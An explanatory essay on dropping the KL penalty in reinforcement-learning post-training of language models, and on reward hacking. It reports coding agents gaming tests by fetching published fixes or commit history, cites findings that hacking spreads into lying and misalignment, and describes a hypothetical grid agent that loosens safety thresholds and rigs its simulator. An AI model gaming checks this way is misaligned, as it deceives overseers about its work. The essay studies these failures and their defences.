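Getting hard problems right doesn't in itself require much KL divergence. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong report raising a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong high school students. If the model started at 1%, the formula for rare outputs gives a minimum KL divergence of 1.6 nats. But a policy reaches this minimum only if it writes the same correct solutions as before, just more often. Training also teaches the model to reason at greater length and to check and revise its work, which changes the wording throughout and so increases the divergence.

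Most of these developers use variants of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm Dr.GRPO is based on. GRPO also divides each response's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if half the responses are right, a right answer's advantage is 2 points higher than a wrong one's. If the trained policy differs from the reference policy by 0.01 nats per token, the difference over a 10,000-token solution is 100 nats. At a penalty weight of 0.04, the value in the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the penalty is 4 points, twice the gap between a right answer and a wrong one.

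Agents produce even longer outputs. Xiaomi trained the models in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) to write code and operate software on sequences of roughly 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, including tool outputs. Even if the model wrote only 50,000 of those tokens, the larger of the two limits Cohen and colleagues gave their silent teacher, 20 nats, would allow an average of 0.0004 nats per token. That is enough to shift every 50–50 choice between two words to about 51–49.

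Rare outputs are also hard to learn because policy gradient training only strengthens what the policy writes during training. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing one particular film quote. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that initially wrote the quote about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. A 1.7-billion-parameter one that started at about 0.5% never learned it, although some of its samples should have earned the reward. Models also failed to learn the quote after fine-tuning had pushed its probability to nearly zero.

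When the reward gave partial credit based on how few edits separated a response from the quote, training could teach behavior that the model had almost never produced before. Clay and colleagues conclude that the barrier to learning such behavior exists only with all-or-nothing rewards, provided the partial credit is accurate. They could make it accurate because they used one quote and one AIME problem, where an AI judge gave credit for five known intermediate results. Across thousands of open-ended tasks, partial credit usually comes from a judge that makes mistakes. The rewards that can move a model furthest from its reference policy may therefore also be easier to exploit.

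### The reasons for dropping the penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but the formula for it in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) has no KL term. The developers of several models explain why they left it out:

- The DAPO researchers argue that the penalty suits training that aligns a model's behavior without moving it far. Learning to reason moves the model far anyway, so they consider the restriction unnecessary.
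- Xiaomi wrote in *MiMo* (2025), about an earlier model, that removing the penalty released the policy's full potential without making training unstable.
- Mistral found in *Magistral* (2025) that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty. Keeping a copy of the reference model to compute the penalty wasn't worth the compute.
- The Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), calls the removal common practice. It says this allows freer updates and caused neither overoptimization nor instability.

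Zhipu AI also left out the KL penalty when it trained *GLM-4.5* (2025) to reason, but did not explain why. The training objective for MiMo-V2.6 has no KL term either.

Most of these reasons concern compute and speed. Policies diverge anyway, which shows that the penalty wasn't restraining them much, but not whether the reward is still reliable that far from the starting policy. Only the Olmo 3 developers address overoptimization directly, and their statement covers only the rewards they used. The DAPO researchers added their techniques one at a time and raised the AIME score from 30 to 50, but their table has no row for the KL term, so it doesn't show the effect of removing the penalty.

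Many of these recipes still limit how much a single update can change the model. DAPO's clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than 28% in one round of sampling and training. DAPO loosened the usual limit of 20% because it held back rare but useful tokens. Neither figure limits the total change over many rounds. At 20% a round, a token's probability can rise from 1% to 50% in 22 rounds, and at 28% in 16, while one of the GLM-4.5 runs lasted about 1,000 steps.

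### Recipes that kept a KL term

Strong results don't require dropping the KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1's objective included a KL penalty toward a reference policy, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The Kimi team also used one to train a 72-billion-parameter model, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek reached 47 on AIME 2024 with its own reinforcement learning on a Qwen model, and the DAPO researchers reached 50 with the same model.

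Other recipes keep the penalty but move the reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* measures divergence from the version of the policy that generated the current batch of responses, which keeps the policy from drifting too far while it trains on the same batch several times. In small experiments that started from scratch and gave a reward only at the end, errors increased during training without the penalty. Because the reference policy is updated after every batch, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can move in total, much as clipping does. As with reference resets, the total penalty weakens with every round.

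*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a strong KL penalty suppresses the exploration that learning needs. It also reports that raising the penalty's weight sharply reduced the ordinary KL divergence, which averages over the trained policy's outputs, but had much less effect on the reverse divergence, which averages over the reference policy's outputs.

Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among ten ways of solving a problem, and the trained policy uses one of them 99.9% of the time. The usual KL divergence, from the trained policy to the reference, is 2.3 nats and can't get much larger even if the policy abandons the other nine entirely. The reverse KL divergence, from the reference to the trained policy, is 5.9 nats and grows without limit as the probabilities of the other nine approach zero. A policy can therefore satisfy a fairly tight KL penalty while losing most of what the reference policy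 could do.

### How much more compute, and what it buys

In each round, the DAPO researchers sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, with at most 20,480 tokens per response, for a total of at most 168 million tokens. Nineteen months later, each training step for MiMo-V2.6 used 16 responses to each of 1,568 prompts and consumed 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, at least 16 times as many.

Xiaomi gives the cost of reinforcement learning for two models, and their scores on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, before and after it:

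| | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.02 trillion | 310 billion |
| Cost of reinforcement learning | $2.6 million | $0.9 million |
| DeepSWE score before | 58.4 | 48.7 |
| DeepSWE score after | 72.6 | 65.7 |

Both scores rose steadily with spending. Under the practitioner's recipe, a developer stops because quality is about to fall, but here the external score, DeepSWE, was still a reason to continue. Its rise is stronger evidence than a rising training reward, because training didn't optimize DeepSWE directly. But DeepSWE measures the same kind of work as many of the training tasks, so it could share some of their flaws.

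For the larger model, generating responses took 43.8% of the compute cost and updating the model took 43.5%. The remaining 12.7%, or about $330,000, went to grading. Much of that paid for an AI grader that uses tools to compare the responses in a group, so two solutions that both pass the tests can earn different rewards.

### Faults the penalty used to discourage

Without the KL term, developers have to discourage strange text in other ways, usually through the reward. Mistral's models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in one answer when they were trained on math and coding problems without any constraint on language. Mistral translated a tenth of the English problems into six other languages and added 0.1 to the reward when the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language, compared with 0.9 for a correct answer. These changes almost eliminated the mixing.

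The DAPO researchers noticed gibberish and repeated words in overly long responses. They weighted every token equally in the training loss, so that long responses counted for more, and reduced the reward for responses that approached the length limit. Zhipu AI added a separate training stage for GLM-4.5 to reduce language mixing, repetition and formatting mistakes. These faults often occurred in less than 1% of outputs, so the developers collected prompts that were likely to trigger them.

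All of these faults are easy to see, and the developers could write a rule or choose prompts for each. A KL penalty discourages all kinds of improbable text, including kinds nobody has listed. It does little to discourage improbable decisions expressed in ordinary text, which are the more serious problem for agents.

### Can automatic checks replace the penalty?

The best argument for dropping the KL term is that the reward no longer needs it as a safeguard against exploitation. DAPO avoids a reward model because reward models are prone to hacking. Its reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and −1 otherwise, and the researchers rewrote the problems so that every answer is an integer, which a program can read without mistakes. A policy can still reach the right number through invalid reasoning, but it has few other ways to exploit the reward.

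Software tests leave more room. While training MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi found that agents with the task of repairing a bug often looked up the published repair instead:

| Software project | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| pytest | Installed a newer release and read its source code |
| Astropy | Downloaded the repaired file from GitHub |
| Matplotlib | Copied the latest version of the whole project |
| Django | Read the bug report's change history |

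In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), agents searched a project's version history for the commit that contained the solution and passed the tests without working out the repair.

A KL penalty would have been a weak defense here. Installing a newer version of a package is an ordinary command, so making a habit of it can take as little KL divergence as the coding assistant's weakened test. The developers' defenses therefore dealt with the environment and the reward:

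1. They removed build logs, leftover patches, caches and later commits that could reveal the solution, and cut the agents' access to the network.

2. They had a separate agent attack each environment, guided by earlier examples of cheating. It discovered many exploits that had not appeared in training. They closed these and repeated the process until the agent found no more.

3. During training they checked transcripts for new tricks, and the AI grader set the reward of every confirmed hack to zero.

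Suppose that among 16 responses to a prompt, eight pass honestly, four pass by cheating and four fail. If the cheating goes undetected, the average reward is 0.75 and each cheating response scores 0.25 above it, so training makes cheating more common. If the grader catches all four and gives them zero reward, the average is 0.5 and each cheating response scores 0.5 below it. If the grader misses one, the average is about 0.56 and that response scores 0.44 above it, more than when all four go undetected.

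The checks can also reject correct solutions. Xiaomi had a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent compare the results with the task description. This exposed overly strict tests that rejected correct solutions and loopholes that let wrong ones pass. For security tasks, in which the agent has to trigger a known bug, Xiaomi rejected AI judges because they gave varying verdicts on the same attempt. Its check accepts an attempt only if it causes the right type of crash in the right place.

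The argument from automatic checks is weakest for tasks that no program can check, and recipes without a KL term have spread to some of these. For professional tasks, a version of MiMo-V2.6 from before reinforcement learning grades the open-ended criteria. AI judges also compare the appearance of websites and other designs. Ackermann and colleagues warn that training without a KL penalty risks reward hacking when the reward comes from a reward model or an AI judge.

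GLM-4.5 is a more encouraging case. Its developers trained it to follow instructions with a reward that combined fixed rules, a reward model and a model that critiques answers. Performance rose along with the reward, and they saw no clear evidence of hacking in about 1,000 steps. They credit the combined reward for this, but don't give a KL setting for that stage.

### Does more reinforcement learning mean more cheating?

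Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always increase cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares ordinary training on coding tasks with training on tasks that contain deliberate loopholes. The researchers started with two models whose earlier training had shaped their character, one through assigned rules and the other through rules grounded in values. They then tested both on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating, and on MASK, a test of lying.

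| | Assigned rules | Value-grounded rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating after ordinary coding training | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| Cheating after training on tasks with loopholes | 52% | 13% |
| Lying before either kind of training | 18.6% | 18.2% |
| Lying after ordinary coding training | 25.2% | 22.7% |

For the model with assigned rules, loopholes in the training tasks raised the cheating rate a hundredfold. On a second benchmark of contradictory tests, based on larger software projects, ordinary training reduced cheating below its original level. But both models lied more often after ordinary training, and the model with assigned rules exploited flawed rewards more often on another test, up from 23% to 30%.

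Li and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree on this question. In some, random errors in the check barely affect the result or only slow learning, and the trained model's wrong programs are ones the base model already wrote. In others, training makes rare cheating common, or systematic errors in the check make performance stall or collapse. Li and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found at Anthropic that reward hacking in production training generalized into broader misalignment. If that result holds widely, a loophole in a coding task can affect behavior far beyond coding.

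Li and colleagues' analysis suggests one reason for the disagreement. Policy gradient training strengthens a response when it scores above the policy's average. Suppose a trick fools the check on 60% of problems. While the policy's overall pass rate is only 30%, the trick beats the average, so training reinforces it. Once the pass rate reaches 80%, the trick does worse than the average, so training suppresses it. More training can therefore increase cheating at first and reduce it later.

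This account is simplified. Among other things, it assumes that the trick is equally common on every problem, and the small multiplication model did not fully satisfy its conditions. The learning rate also mattered. When the check accepted the wrong answer on only one problem, all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates suppressed that answer, and all ten at each of the two highest amplified it.

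The check's overall error rate was a poor predictor of cheating. It explained 12% of the variation, while the number of problems that shared the same accepted wrong answer explained 43%. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors produced models whose accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also found, when they stretched the tails of a reward, that equally accurate rewards were not equally exploitable. Li and colleagues advise developers to look first for wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts.

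### When competence makes a fixed objective dangerous

In the cases so far, developers could find a loophole and close it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this stops working once an agent is capable enough. Their example is a coding agent that maintains power grid software and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes create a serious risk of a blackout. An agent that took random actions would probably cause little harm, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill.

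They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. The designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment, and the agent then finds the policy that maximizes it. They compare two baselines:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best that a policy can do without any information about the environment or the designer's goals. They describe this as useless but benign.
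- The primordial value, V̄, is what a capable agent achieves by maximizing a reward unrelated to the designer's goals. They expect it to be much worse, because the agent would use its skill to rearrange the world in arbitrary ways.

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold V† between the two. Their first theorem gives the minimum information that a safe proxy reward r̂ has to contain about the true reward r*:

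$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x. Each outcome has an average chance, over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p_att is the largest of these averages.

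Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, on a scale from −1 to 1. The KL factor is then about 4 bits. If even the easiest outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits. A comparison between two given responses supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used has 300,000. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger, because describing even one outcome in full might take terabytes.

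The factor 1/p_att is large because the designer has to plan for every situation in advance. Naming one safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't bring it about. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that the agent can bring about any given outcome, the designer has to list about a million safe ones before the agent can expect to be able to bring one about.

The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another. A second theorem lets groups of outcomes share the same reward. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly reduces the information needed, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same situations. This step is the most open to objection, because if people's preferences divide outcomes into a few broad kinds, and a capable agent can nearly always bring about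 any of them, p_att is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The danger of a fixed objective therefore depends on how well the designer's preferences generalize, which the theorems assume and don't establish.

### The right limit on capability

Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capability can prevent the catastrophe. They start from a mixture of the best uninformed policies and maximize the proxy reward minus a KL penalty for moving away from that mixture. If some of the starting policies are sometimes better than others, then however few bits the proxy is allowed, some choice of proxy and penalty strength lets the agent do better than V₀. They call this Goldilocks' law. It works for the same reason that any positively correlated proxy reward helps at first in ordinary training.

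The theorem gives practitioners less support than it seems to, because it shows that a suitable proxy exists but not that any reasonably accurate one will work, or how to find the right penalty strength. It also assumes a reference policy that is harmless because it has no information about the environment. A pretrained language model has a great deal of such information, so staying close to it gives weaker protection. The paper describes regularization toward a base model and early stopping as the two usual ways to limit capability, and acknowledges that both also limit the system's usefulness. Training longer without the KL term gives up much of this protection in exchange for capability.

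Cutting off an agent's network access also limits the effects it can have, while leaving the policy free to learn. But a coding agent trained without network access often needs it once deployed. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designer keep updating the objective as the agent works, and Xiaomi's audits during training do something similar on a small scale.

Marklund and colleagues' theorems cover an agent that knows its environment and maximizes the proxy reward exactly. Developers usually train a model for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters, so the deployed model doesn't explicitly maximize anything. The paper leaves open when such a system is safe.
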